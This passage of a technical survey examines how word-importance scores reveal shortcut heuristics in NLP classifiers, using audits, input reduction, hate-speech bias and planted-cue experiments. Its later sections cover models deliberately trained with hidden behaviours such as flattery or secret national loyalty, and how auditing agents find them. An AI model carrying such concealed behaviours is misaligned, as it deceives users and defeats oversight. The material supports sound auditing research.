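Researchers developed this method between 2018 and 2021 on systems that return a single label or a short answer, so they did not have to decide how to score words the model had already generated. The audits differ mainly in how well their tests distinguish the suspected heuristic from other explanations.

### Question words that barely count

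Mudrakarta and colleagues audited three question-answering systems in 2018. In the system that answers questions about pictures, the words that most often had the highest integrated-gradients score were "color", "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". Nouns and other informative words often scored close to zero. The researchers suspected that the system uses the generic words to identify the type of answer needed, such as a colour or a number, and then uses the picture to choose among the few likely answers of that type.

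The tests with "color" alone and with empty questions showed how much of the system's accuracy comes from the picture. Another test replaced the subject of each question with a noun that consistently had low importance scores, such as "childhood" or "tweet". The system gave the same answer for 75.6% of the questions it had originally got right. This is consistent with the system ignoring nouns, but many of the new questions are nonsense, so there is no right answer to compare with.

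The test with meaningless openings avoids this problem, because the whole question stays in place and its right answer stays the same.

| Opening added to the question | Scores of its words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | | 61.1% |
| in not a lot of words | high | 35.5% |
| in not many words | high | 32.5% |
| what is the answer to | high | 31.7% |
| all three of the above combined | high | 19% |
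| tell me | low | 51.3% |
| answer this for me | low | 49.8% |
| answer this | low | 55.7% |
| all three of the above combined | low | 46.9% |

The combined rows count a question as correct only if the system answers it correctly with all three openings.

The low-scoring openings, which serve as the control, lowered performance by 14.2 points when combined. The high-scoring ones lowered it by 42.1 points, though they add no more content. The scores predicted which openings would lower performance more, and a system that used the meaning of the question would not be expected to treat the two groups differently. Length does not explain the gap, since "in not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words but their effects differ by 17 points. The main weakness is the small number of openings, two of which are nearly the same phrase.

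The second system answers questions about tables by choosing a short sequence of operations, such as "take the first row" or "take the maximum". Asked which nation earned the most gold medals, it chose "first", and the word "gold" had a high importance score for that choice. The answer was right only because the table listed the countries in order of rank. When the tables were altered to test for this dependence on row order, accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%. This test is more natural than the added openings, because people often sort tables differently.

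Mudrakarta and colleagues also added phrases to the table questions. Accuracy fell to 5.6% with two phrases built from words that trigger irrelevant operations, and to 27.1% with two phrases of low-scoring words. They emphasise the drop to 3.3% with four trigger phrases, but comparing two phrases of each kind is fairer.

Mudrakarta and colleagues used the scores to predict when the third system, which finds answers in a passage, would fail. Other researchers had tried to fool such systems by adding a misleading sentence to the passage. Mudrakarta and colleagues expected this trick to fail when the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective that had scored high in the question. In 1,000 cases, the trick failed 63% of the time when such a word was missing and 40% of the time otherwise. The scores therefore helped predict behaviour on new inputs, but were far from enough to predict a single case.

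### Cutting a question down to one word

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) removed words from the input one at a time, a procedure called input reduction. They scored every word by gradient times input, deleted the lowest-scoring one, and rescored the rest, continuing for as long as the model gave its original answer. They also considered several low-scoring words for deletion at each step to find the shortest input that kept the answer.

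Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model gave the answer stated in the accompanying passage, his Colorado Springs experiments, with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was reduced to "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. On average, questions about passages and questions about pictures both shrank to 2.3 words. In a third task, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The second sentence shrank to an average of 1.5 words.

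People could not answer most of the reduced questions. Their score fell from 80.6 to 31.7 on questions about passages, and their accuracy fell from 76.1% to 40.6% on questions about pictures. Feng and colleagues also showed people a reduced question next to one with randomly deleted words. For questions about passages, people's preferences split almost evenly, 54 to 46.

Feng and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to treating "did" as the model's reason for its answer. A one-word question is unlike anything in the training data, and neural networks are often confident about such inputs. Training rewards a model for choosing the right answer to proper questions and never teaches it to become unsure when a question makes no sense. The model may therefore answer the full question for good reasons and still give the same answer to a fragment, because nothing in the fragment suggests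 a different one.

To test whether this confidence could change separately from accuracy, they trained the models further to be unsure about the reduced inputs while staying accurate on ordinary ones. Accuracy barely changed in any of the three tasks, but the average reduced question about a passage grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?" instead of "did". Training on randomly shortened inputs had no such effect. So at least part of the original result came from how the models treat fragments, and that part is weak evidence of how they read whole questions.

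For the sentence-pair task, Feng and colleagues also gave a second model, with a different design, 50 reduced inputs for each of the three labels. It chose the same label as the first model 81.3% of the time, compared with about 33% expected from guessing. The two models had probably learned some of the same associations from their training data, such as the one between "dancing" and contradiction in one of the examples.

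The first step of a reduction is better evidence than the last because its importance scores are for a question that someone actually asked. In "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", "Broncos" had the lowest score of any word, although the passage gives different practice sites for the Broncos and the Panthers. This suggests that the model did not check which team the question was about. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would test this with an ordinary question that has a different right answer.

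The reductions also show how unstable the scores for one sentence can be. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, deleting a single low-scoring word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. An auditor who saw only one of these versions could have concluded that the word mattered most or that it mattered least, depending on the version.

### Group names in a hate-speech classifier

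In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) suspected that hate-speech classifiers use names of groups, such as "muslim" or "gay", as a heuristic, and so flag harmless posts by or about those groups. They fine-tuned BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. Their annotators had marked 2,027 of the posts as hateful.

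They scored words by sampling and occlusion, a method from Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*. Its purpose is to measure what a word contributes in general, which ordinary removal does not do. If a negative film review contains "not interesting", deleting "interesting" makes the review less negative, so removal scores "interesting" as a negative word. Sampling and occlusion varies the neighbouring words to cancel this effect:

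$$s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[f\big(x^{(k)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)} \text{ with word } i \text{ masked}\big)\Big]$$

Each $x^{(k)}$ is a copy of the text in which a language model has replaced the words around word $i$ but left word $i$ and the more distant words unchanged. For the hate-speech classifier, $f$ is the logit for "hate" minus the logit for "not hate". Jin and colleagues used 20 samples and replaced 10 neighbouring words, so scoring each word takes 40 runs of the classifier.

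Kennedy and colleagues averaged each word's scores across their test posts. The top 20 contained many slurs, as it should, but also "mosques", "jews", "islam", "homosexuality", "mexican" and "muslim". It also contained "nihon", "niro" and "nitrous", which are unrelated to hate but begin with the same two letters as the top-ranked slur. This may be because BERT splits rare words into fragments, so unrelated words can share a fragment with a slur.

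A high score from this method is easy to misread because the method averages over the neighbouring words, so it cannot show whether the model takes them into account. Of the imaginary models from the first section, model H refuses whenever "kill" appears, and model C makes an exception for "kill process". Suppose the language model proposes "process" as the neighbour of "kill" in one sample out of ten. Masking "kill" lowers model H's output by 2 every time, so its score is 2. It lowers model C's output by 0 once and by 2 nine times, so the score is 1.8. The scores are nearly equal, and in both models "kill" gets the same score in "kill process" as in "kill neighbour", so comparing contexts no longer exposes the heuristic as it did with ordinary removal.

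The result also depends on which words are sampled. Jin and colleagues trained their language model on the same texts as the classifier. In a collection like Gab's, the model may often put hostile words around "muslim", so a high average score may only reflect how the classifier treats the word in hostile contexts.

Evidence about context therefore has to come from testing the classifier on texts. Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 New York Times articles, each containing at least one of 25 group names, and assumed that the articles contained no hate speech outside quotations. The classifier flagged about 22% of them as hate speech. The 25 names came from the highest-weighted words in a simpler classifier, so the test does not depend on the scores for BERT.

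News articles differ from Gab posts in many other ways, any of which could cause false alarms. To measure the effect of the names, Kennedy and colleagues deleted all 25 from both the training posts and the articles, then retrained the classifier. It flagged about 10% of the articles, so roughly half of the false alarms had depended on the names.

### Training against the scores

Deleting the names has an obvious drawback, because a post may be hateful only on account of the group it attacks. Kennedy and colleagues therefore kept the names in the text and penalised their importance scores during training:

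$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} s_w^2$$

Training minimizes $L$. $L_{\text{task}}$ measures classification errors, $S$ is the set of group names, and $s_w$ is the sampling-and-occlusion score of each name in the post $x$. The penalty strength $\alpha$ sets how much accuracy the classifier should give up to bring those scores close to zero.

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) later reran most of these experiments in *Reproducibility Report*. The table gives the average results from both papers, along with the share of New York Times articles that the classifier correctly left unflagged. F1, which runs from 0 to 100, combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful (precision) with the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags (recall).

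| Training on Gab posts | F1 on Gab | Articles unflagged | F1 in rerun | Articles unflagged in rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 77.8% | 60.1 | 70.5% |
| Group names deleted | 63.4 | 89.8% | 57.8 | 84.4% |
| Penalty 0.1 on removal scores | 64.1 | 89.4% | 56.5 | 90.2% |
| Penalty 0.1 on sampling and occlusion | 69.5 | 83.2% | 64.2 | 74.6% |
| Penalty 1.0 on sampling and occlusion | 66.7 | 90.1% | not run | not run |

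With the stronger penalty, accuracy on the articles rose from 77.8% to 90.1%, while F1 on Gab fell by 1.2 points, less than the standard deviation between training runs (about 3 points). Deleting the names gave nearly the same accuracy on the articles but lowered F1 by 4.5 points, mainly because the classifier found only 60.1% of the hateful posts, compared with 69.4% under the stronger penalty.

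Kennedy and colleagues suggest that the penalty works because of the averaging. It discourages the model from relying on the name across many different neighbouring words, but leaves it fairly free to use the name in combination with particular hostile words. A penalty on ordinary removal scores also discourages those combinations. The results fit this explanation, since the removal penalty produced a lower F1 at a similar accuracy on the articles, but the difference of 2.5 points is too small to confirm it. Averaging may therefore make the score a good target for training, even though it also makes the score poor evidence of a heuristic.

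The rerun supports the weaker penalty, though its figures are lower throughout. Purohit and colleagues wrote that they could not confirm the advantage in recall over deleting the names, but their results show recall of 66.2% with the penalty and 56.0% with deletion. They had slower hardware and too little time to repeat the sampling-and-occlusion runs several times. Their results were less favourable for classifiers trained on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Kennedy and colleagues had reported that the stronger penalty raised accuracy on the articles from 92.3% to 95.4%, but in the rerun accuracy fell from 91.9% to 90.9%.

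Once a model has been trained to keep the scores of group names low, low scores no longer show an auditor that the model ignores those names. Kennedy and colleagues found that "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking after training with the penalty, but this only confirms that the penalty lowered the scores as intended. The accuracy on the news articles is independent evidence because it is measured without the scores.

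In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested whether 16 versions of importance scores reflect bias in BERT-type classifiers and in newer chat models such as Qwen3 and Llama 3.2. They measured bias directly by replacing the words for one group with words for another and recording how much the predicted probability changed. They then checked whether the group words' scores were higher in the texts where this change was larger.

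With scores based on removal or on the length of a gradient vector, predictions that scored high on the group words generally changed more when the group was swapped. Wang and colleagues split 4,000 predictions by Qwen3-4B on comments that mention race into two halves by the gradient norm on the group words. Swapping the group changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the half with higher norms and 0.09 in the other. Asking Qwen3-4B whether its own predictions relied on bias was much less useful. It flagged only 86 of the 4,000, and those had a smaller average change than the rest.

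Removal-based scores and most scores based on gradient length still detected biased predictions in BERT classifiers trained with a penalty on feature-importance scores. Attention-based scores became much worse at detecting them, particularly when the penalty also used attention. An auditor of such a model should therefore use a different score from the one in the penalty, or test for bias directly by swapping group names.

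The scores were less reliable for choosing the fairest of several models than for ranking texts within one model. None of the methods consistently did as well as swapping the groups in a few hundred validation texts, which also usually needs less computation. Wang and colleagues suggest that training a model to reduce bias changes the scores themselves, which makes the size of the scores hard to compare between models.

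### Combining scores with word statistics

Kennedy and colleagues began with a suspicion about particular words. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, looked for suspicious words automatically, by comparing the model's importance scores with statistics from its training data. For each word $w$ and label $y$ they calculated the local mutual information:

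$$\text{LMI}(w, y) = p(w, y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

The logarithm is large when the label is much more common among texts with the word than among texts in general. The first factor gives more weight to words that occur often with the label. Suppose three labels are equally common. If a word and the label "contradiction" occur together in 1% of the data, and 80% of the word's occurrences have that label, the LMI is about 0.009. A word that always has the label but accounts for only 0.01% of the data has an LMI of about 0.0001. The top of the list therefore consists largely of common words such as "not", "do" and "is", along with punctuation and numbers.

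Du and colleagues checked whether the words with the highest integrated-gradients scores were among the 5% of words most strongly associated with each label. In MNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs, the highest-scoring word was in this group for 25.3% of training examples, and at least one of the top three was for 66.0%. In FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against evidence, the shares were 10.8% and 31.4%. Du and colleagues concluded that the models prefer words that are statistically tied to a label.

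These shares are hard to interpret without knowing how often a word chosen at random from the text would be in the head. The head is only 5% of the vocabulary, but it contains many of the most common words and makes up a much larger part of ordinary text, so the 25.3% might be no higher than chance.

They also found that the highest-scoring word was usually in the second sentence in MNLI (75.8% to 96.3% of examples, depending on the label) and in the claim in FEVER (83.8% to 99.9%). This would make sense if the models had learned the habits of the people who wrote those sentences, such as using "not" to create a contradiction. But Du and colleagues computed the scores only for the final part of the network, which receives BERT's output. The numbers at each word's position in that output already contain information from the rest of the input, so a high score at "not" in the second sentence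 could partly reflect the first sentence.

Their stronger evidence comes from a training experiment. They gave each example a shortcut degree, based on whether one of its two highest-scoring words was in the head and on how little its scores had changed since the first pass through the data. Then they trained a new model to be less confident on examples with a high shortcut degree. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples stayed at about 84%, while accuracy on HANS, a set of artificial sentence pairs designed to detect models that rely on shared words, rose from 52.2% to 58.0%.

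As a control, the researchers shuffled the shortcut degrees among the examples. HANS accuracy still rose to 55.3%, so about half of the gain did not depend on identifying the right examples. On a set of difficult MNLI examples, however, the shuffled degrees lowered accuracy from 75.4% to 73.7%, while the original degrees raised it to 77.1%. The combination of scores and statistics therefore helped identify which examples were too easy, although it did not prove that any particular word was a shortcut.

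*The Reliability Paradox*, by Bihani and Rayz, used the same comparison to label individual predictions as shortcuts. It tested five models on eight classification tasks and labelled more than half of the predictions as shortcut-based in every case, with a maximum of 97.4%. In the example "This is awesome!", it counts both "!" and "awesome" as shortcuts to a positive label, although "awesome" is a good reason to call the sentence positive. The comparison finds words that predict a label and matter to the model. Sound evidence also fits that description, so someone still has to decide which words a competent reader would use.

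### From candidate cues to tested ones

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search and adds an intervention test, but does not use importance scores. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns that should not decide the answer. It writes each pattern as a short function that returns true or false for any text, such as one that checks whether the second sentence contains a negation word. The method can therefore test patterns that a score for a single word cannot express, such as the overlap between two sentences or their relative length.

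For MNLI, the system used a sample of 5,000 examples and worked as follows:

1. The language model suggested 625 patterns. Removing faulty and duplicate ones left 172.
2. Statistical tests selected patterns associated with a label, and the system repeated the tests on examples it had set aside. It kept the ten best patterns.
3. The system checked examples where the pattern was present but the associated label was wrong, to see whether the classifier chose that label too often.
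4. GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, and a second language model checked the result. A pattern counted as confirmed if the rewriting made the classifier significantly less likely to choose the associated label.

The fourth step confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive training. The table shows five of the patterns. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern in the data. The last number is the average fall in the label's probability after the rewriting.

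| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Confirmed for | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | follows | 3.49 | both | 15.0 |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | neither | 3.26 | both | 11.1 |
| Negation word in the second sentence | contradicts | 2.86 | both | 7.9 |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | contradicts | 5.39 | BERT only | 6.8 |
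| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | contradicts | 10.01 | neither | 7.4 |

A strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. RoBERTa's results support this, since three patterns that affected BERT changed RoBERTa's probabilities by less than 3 points. Ravuru and Srivastava also take the last row as proof, but it is a poor example. Removing that pattern had about as much effect as removing negation words, and the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to confirm a real effect.

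The rewriting also helps with the problem of "awesome". In two collections of film reviews, the statistical steps selected words of praise and criticism. There were enough examples to test 13 of these patterns, and the system confirmed none of them. Since the rewriting has to preserve the review's verdict, it can replace "superb" only with another expression of approval, and the classifier then gives the same answer. The classifier responds the same way to other words with a similar meaning, but this does not mean that it ignores "superb".

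The system confirmed all ten selected patterns for both models on a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. Six contained names of religious, ethnic or sexual groups, the kind of cue Kennedy and colleagues had also found. A simpler search, which ranked single words by their association with the label, returned only insults in its top ten. The confirmed patterns also included insults such as "idiot", whose removal lowered the probability of a toxic verdict by 66.8 percentage points in one BERT run. An insult is a reasonable sign of toxicity, so people still have to judge which confirmed cues are legitimate.

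The size of each effect is also uncertain because the system removed all the patterns in a text together, so the measured fall is an upper limit on what any one of them contributed. When patterns were removed separately, nine of the ten in the comments still passed for BERT. In a manual check of 100 rewritten texts, the correct label still applied to 94. But even careful rewriting may change other things, such as tone or sentence length. The system can also only find patterns that fit into a line of code, which excludes shortcuts based on topic or style.

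## Experiments with planted shortcuts

If an audit of an ordinary classifier finds nothing suspicious, either the model follows no heuristic or the feature-importance scores failed to reveal it. To remove this doubt, researchers plant a shortcut by adding a cue to the training data and tying it to a label, then confirm that the trained model follows it. They then know which words decide the output, so a scoring method that ranks other words higher has failed. The review *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that words people mark as evidence cannot provide this known answer. Comparing the scores with those words tests only whether the scores are plausible.

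Planting a shortcut shows whether a method misses a heuristic known to be there. Measuring how often the method raises false alarms requires separate tests on irrelevant text.

### Three planted rules

Bastings and colleagues planted cues in three collections of English texts: short excerpts from film reviews (about 20 tokens each), full reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word after another. The cues were invented tokens that occurred nowhere in the original texts, so no ordinary example could contradict the rule. In a later summary, also titled *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, two of the researchers, Filippova and Ebert (2022), call two of these tokens "zeroa" and "onea". With those names, the three rules are:

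- **Single token:** a text with "zeroa" has label 0, and a text with "onea" has label 1.
- **Token in context:** "zeroa" and "onea" set the label only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** the label is 0 if "zeroa" comes before "onea" and 1 if it comes after.

Under the ordered-pair rule, "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets label 0, the negative one, despite its praise. The same sentence with only "zeroa" keeps its positive label. Real shortcuts can also have this structure, as in "3 out of 10", where the "3" means little without the words that follow it.

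To create each planted example, the researchers took a real text, inserted the tokens at random positions, and set the label by the rule. These examples made each collection 20% larger. For rules with two tokens, they also put one token into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the model could not treat every text with an odd token as a special case.

Two checks confirm that a model uses the cue. First, the model must be almost always right on test texts that all contain the cue and are labeled by the rule. The lowest accuracy on any of these tests was 99.7% for BERT and 99.8% for the LSTM. Second, Bastings and colleagues ran the same tests on models trained without the cue, because the ordinary words in those texts might also have predicted the labels. These models all scored 50%, no better than guessing, so only the planted tokens can explain the near-perfect accuracy.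 The models trained with the cue had also learned their ordinary task, since their accuracy on unmodified texts fell by an average of at most 0.6 points.

### Precision at k and mean rank

Bastings and colleagues grade each scoring method in two ways. Let $k$ be the number of tokens in the planted cue, which is 1 for the single token and 2 for the other rules. Precision at $k$ is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring tokens that belong to the cue, averaged over the test texts $D$:

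$$\text{p@}k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{|T_k(x) \cap G(x)|}{k}$$

Here $T_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring tokens in text $x$, and $G(x)$ is the set of planted tokens. Mean rank is how far down the ranking a reader must go, on average, to find the whole cue. Its best possible value is $k$.

Suppose a method ranks one planted token first and the other third. Precision at 2 is 0.5, and the rank is 3. If the other token is fifteenth instead, precision is still 0.5 but the rank is 15. An auditor who reads only the top five words will then see just one of the rule's two tokens.

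The table gives precision as a range over the three collections. Integrated gradients explain the logit. Their reference input is masked text for BERT and text made of unknown-word tokens for the LSTM. LIME uses 3,000 altered copies of each text.

| Model | Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT | Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
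| BERT | Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LSTM | Gradient norm | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| LSTM | Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.71–0.79 |
| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

For BERT, the gradient norm is the best method, with the best possible mean rank in all nine tests. Even when a single token fully decides the label, gradient times input misses it in 41% to 71% of texts. On the LSTM, gradient times input is better for single tokens. It always finds them, while the gradient norm finds them in at least 95% of the film reviews but only 37% of the comments. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy, but they did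 not test this.

A method's success at finding one planted token also doesn't reliably predict its success at finding two. On full reviews with the LSTM, gradient times input had a precision of 1.00 for the single-token shortcut but only 0.35 for the token-in-context shortcut, which uses two tokens. Its mean rank for the two-token shortcut was 212, worse than the 161 from a random ordering. A method with signed scores can do worse than chance if it scores one of the planted tokens as evidence against the label and so ranks it near the bottom.

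Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods mean little. Even a method with perfect precision does not reveal the shortcut's rule. For the ordered pair, it highlights "zeroa" and "onea" in texts with either label, and the auditor still has to notice that their order matters.

### Settings that change the verdict

A gradient method produces a vector for each token (768 numbers in this version of BERT), and software has to turn it into one score. The score can be the vector's norm, which is its length, or the mean of its components, which some researchers use. For a vector with components 3 and −3, the norm is about 4.2, but the mean is 0 because the components cancel out. On single tokens in short reviews, switching from the norm to the mean lowered the precision for BERT from 0.99 to about 0.42.

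*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) used the mean to summarise both gradients and integrated gradients. According to Bastings and colleagues, this explains why its scores found single planted tokens in short reviews only 12% to 13% of the time. The mean can't be the whole explanation, since gradients summarised this way still reached about 0.42 in Bastings and colleagues' own test. But another way of summarising the same gradients finds almost all of the planted shortcuts in BERT, so anyone who saw only the 12% to 13% result would have wrongly concluded that gradients are nearly useless for finding them.

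For integrated gradients, the reference input matters just as much. These are the precisions for single tokens in BERT, with the logit as the explained number:

| Reference input | Short reviews | Full reviews | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Mask markers | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Padding markers | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

Padding worked best as the reference input for short reviews and worst for full ones. The all-zeros input, the preferred choice in the paper that introduced integrated gradients, did no better than masking in any of the nine tests on BERT. With masking, explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered precision on the comments from 0.69 to 0.27. Raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference in most cases, so extra computation usually did not make up for a poor reference input.

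LIME did benefit from more computation. Increasing the number of altered copies from 100 to 1,000 raised its precision on the single-token shortcut in comments from 0.67 to 0.98. Its precision also depended on what replaced the deleted words. On the token-in-context shortcut in short reviews, precision was 0.88 with the unknown-word marker and 0.62 with the mask marker. Bastings and colleagues think this is because the text used to fine-tune BERT contains the unknown-word marker but not the mask marker.

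An auditor can choose a method the same way, by planting a rule of the suspected type in a copy of the training data, training a model of the same design, and checking which settings reveal the rule. Filippova and Ebert advise repeating the test for shortcuts that involve grammar or the overlap between texts, because the published results cover only shortcuts made of particular words.

### Known and unknown cues

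Calculating precision at $k$ requires knowing the planted tokens. An auditor usually doesn't know the cue and may not even have a text that contains it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using models that classify X-rays of hands and knees or photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

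They counted a model as relying on a cue if it moved more than 85% of images from other classes into the cue's class when the cue was added. In a normal model, no cue moved as many as 10%. They then used an index of visual similarity to compare heat maps, which score the importance of each part of an image. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and above 0.75 is high. The last column gives the integrated gradients results for the tag on hand X-rays.

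| Measure | Heat maps compared | Good result | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | The cue-reliant model's map of an image with the tag, and an ideal map that marks only the tag | High | 0.67 |
| Cause for concern | The cue-reliant and normal models' maps of an image without the tag | Low | 0.35 |
| False alarm | The cue-reliant and normal models' maps of an image with the tag | Low | 0.53 |

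The methods could mostly confirm that a model relied on the tag or the stripes when the researchers knew what to look for, but they worked poorly for the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag in normal models that did not use it.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods give no reliable warning of an unknown cue. The cause-for-concern figure of 0.35 fits this conclusion poorly, because it counts as weak similarity on their own scale, which means that the two models' maps did differ. But an auditor would find such a difference hard to use, since auditors rarely have a normal model for comparison and could not tell from two different maps which model is faulty or why.

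Their experiment with 200 people is more direct. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, and the researchers told only one group about possible cues. For models that relied on these cues, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with heat maps, whether or not participants knew about the cues. The only participants who clearly rejected these models, with a median of 2, knew about the cues and saw scores for named concepts instead of heat maps. This type of explanation requires someone to specify the concept in advance.

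These numbers do not transfer directly to language models, and Adebayo and colleagues say they are unsure how far their findings extend beyond images. A planted word resembles the hospital tag because it has a definite place in the input. The blur is closer to a shortcut based on writing style or topic, which no single word carries. In both images and text, a score can only highlight something that is in the input. If a model refuses every request that contains a certain rare word, scores can't point to that word unless some of the scored requests contain it, however many are scored.

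Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted ordinary adjectives, first names or pronouns in film reviews, then asked nine graduate students to find the cue from ten reviews that the model had misclassified. The students knew that the cue was the presence or absence of specific words, and they could try their own texts on the model. They identified 31.6% of the cues with integrated gradients and 47.0% with Pezeshkpour and colleagues' combined method, which finds the training examples that most influenced a prediction and highlights the important words in them. Nine people are too few for a firm comparison. An invented token such as "zeroa" looks odd when highlighted, but a common adjective does not, so a high precision at $k$ may overstate what a person would notice.

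### Planted cues in larger language models

BERT and the LSTM are small classifiers, but researchers have also used known cues to test larger models that generate text. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), for example, planted actors' names in film reviews.

Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, 2024) put the cue in the prompt instead of the training data. They tested six models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. In one task, the prompt shows "aa" becoming "aaaa" and "hh" becoming "hhhh", which fits both adding two letters and doubling the number of letters. A single example, "vvv" becoming "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. The model must then apply the rule to "i". Using the decisive example is sound reasoning rather than a shortcut, but as with a planted shortcut,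 researchers know which part of the input the model should rely on, because only that example settles the rule.

The researchers added up the token scores in each example and checked whether the decisive example had the highest total. They counted only questions that the model answered correctly. Removal generally worked best. Among the gradient methods, the gradient norm was usually the best, as in BERT, and integrated gradients were the worst. No method did well on three of the six tasks. The gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models, so success on a small model is weak evidence that a method will work on a large one.

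Removal ranked the decisive example among the top two of ten in only 58.2% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. The task had two possible rules, choosing a letter by its position or choosing the odd one out, and Gemma-2-2B strongly defaulted to position. Without the decisive example, it was right 98.0% of the time when the rule was position and 0.5% of the time when the rule was the odd one out. When the default is correct, deleting the decisive example hardly changes the answer, so the example gets a low score. This default is a heuristic that no part of the prompt contains, so scores for the prompt cannot show it directly.

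Scores for a model's internal features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can associate with a meaning, have a related weakness. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared pairs of texts with a known difference in sentiment. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the scores reached 0.792 for locating an inserted sentiment signal but only 0.520 for locating a deleted one.

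Other recent experiments plant whole behaviours and use tools that don't score words, but they are still informative about unknown cues. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent that did not know the behaviour investigated each model and made ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best tool had another model write many varied texts for the target to continue, and raised this to 58.0%. This was more than any tool that read or modified the model's internal activity. Those internal tools helped with some of the models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but made little difference for those trained on demonstrations of it.

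The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to have one of three quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the topic is military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Tools that read internal activity still found the quirk far more easily in some models than in others. It was often hardest to find when they mixed it into the model's regular training data, which is closer to how a natural heuristic arises. Bastings and colleagues planted all their cues in one way, so their results may depend on that method.

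### Planted and natural heuristics

Natural cues usually compete with other evidence, unlike planted cues, which decide the label almost every time. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested one natural cue, the numerical ratings that appear in some film reviews. Removing the rating changed BERT's prediction on 9% of the reviews that had one, and reversing it, for instance from 1 to 9, changed the prediction on 34%. The model used the rating together with the rest of the text, and the two usually agreed. Integrated gradients ranked the rating among the top five tokens in 78% of these reviews. It is hard to say whether 78% is too low or too high, because nobody knows which reviews' predictions depended on the rating. Planted cues avoid this problem only because they are stronger than most natural cues.

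A natural cue may also be a group of words with similar meanings. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to find unexpected behaviour in language models and look for its causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a random-number function with inputs named "max" and "min". It misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. "Upper" and "lower" also caused the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not, so the model was apparently responding to any names that suggest a range. High importance scores on "max" and "min" would be a useful clue, but they would not show which other names cause the error.

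Karvonen and colleagues also tested three tools that read internal activity and had helped to find planted behaviours in earlier studies. None of them improved an AI agent's predictions of whether a given edit would change a natural behaviour. The researchers suggest that a planted behaviour often shows up as a concept unrelated to the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural one is an ordinary part of the prompt. They did not test importance scores for words, which are at least designed to link parts of the prompt to the output, but success with planted cues may not carry over to natural behaviours for these scores either.

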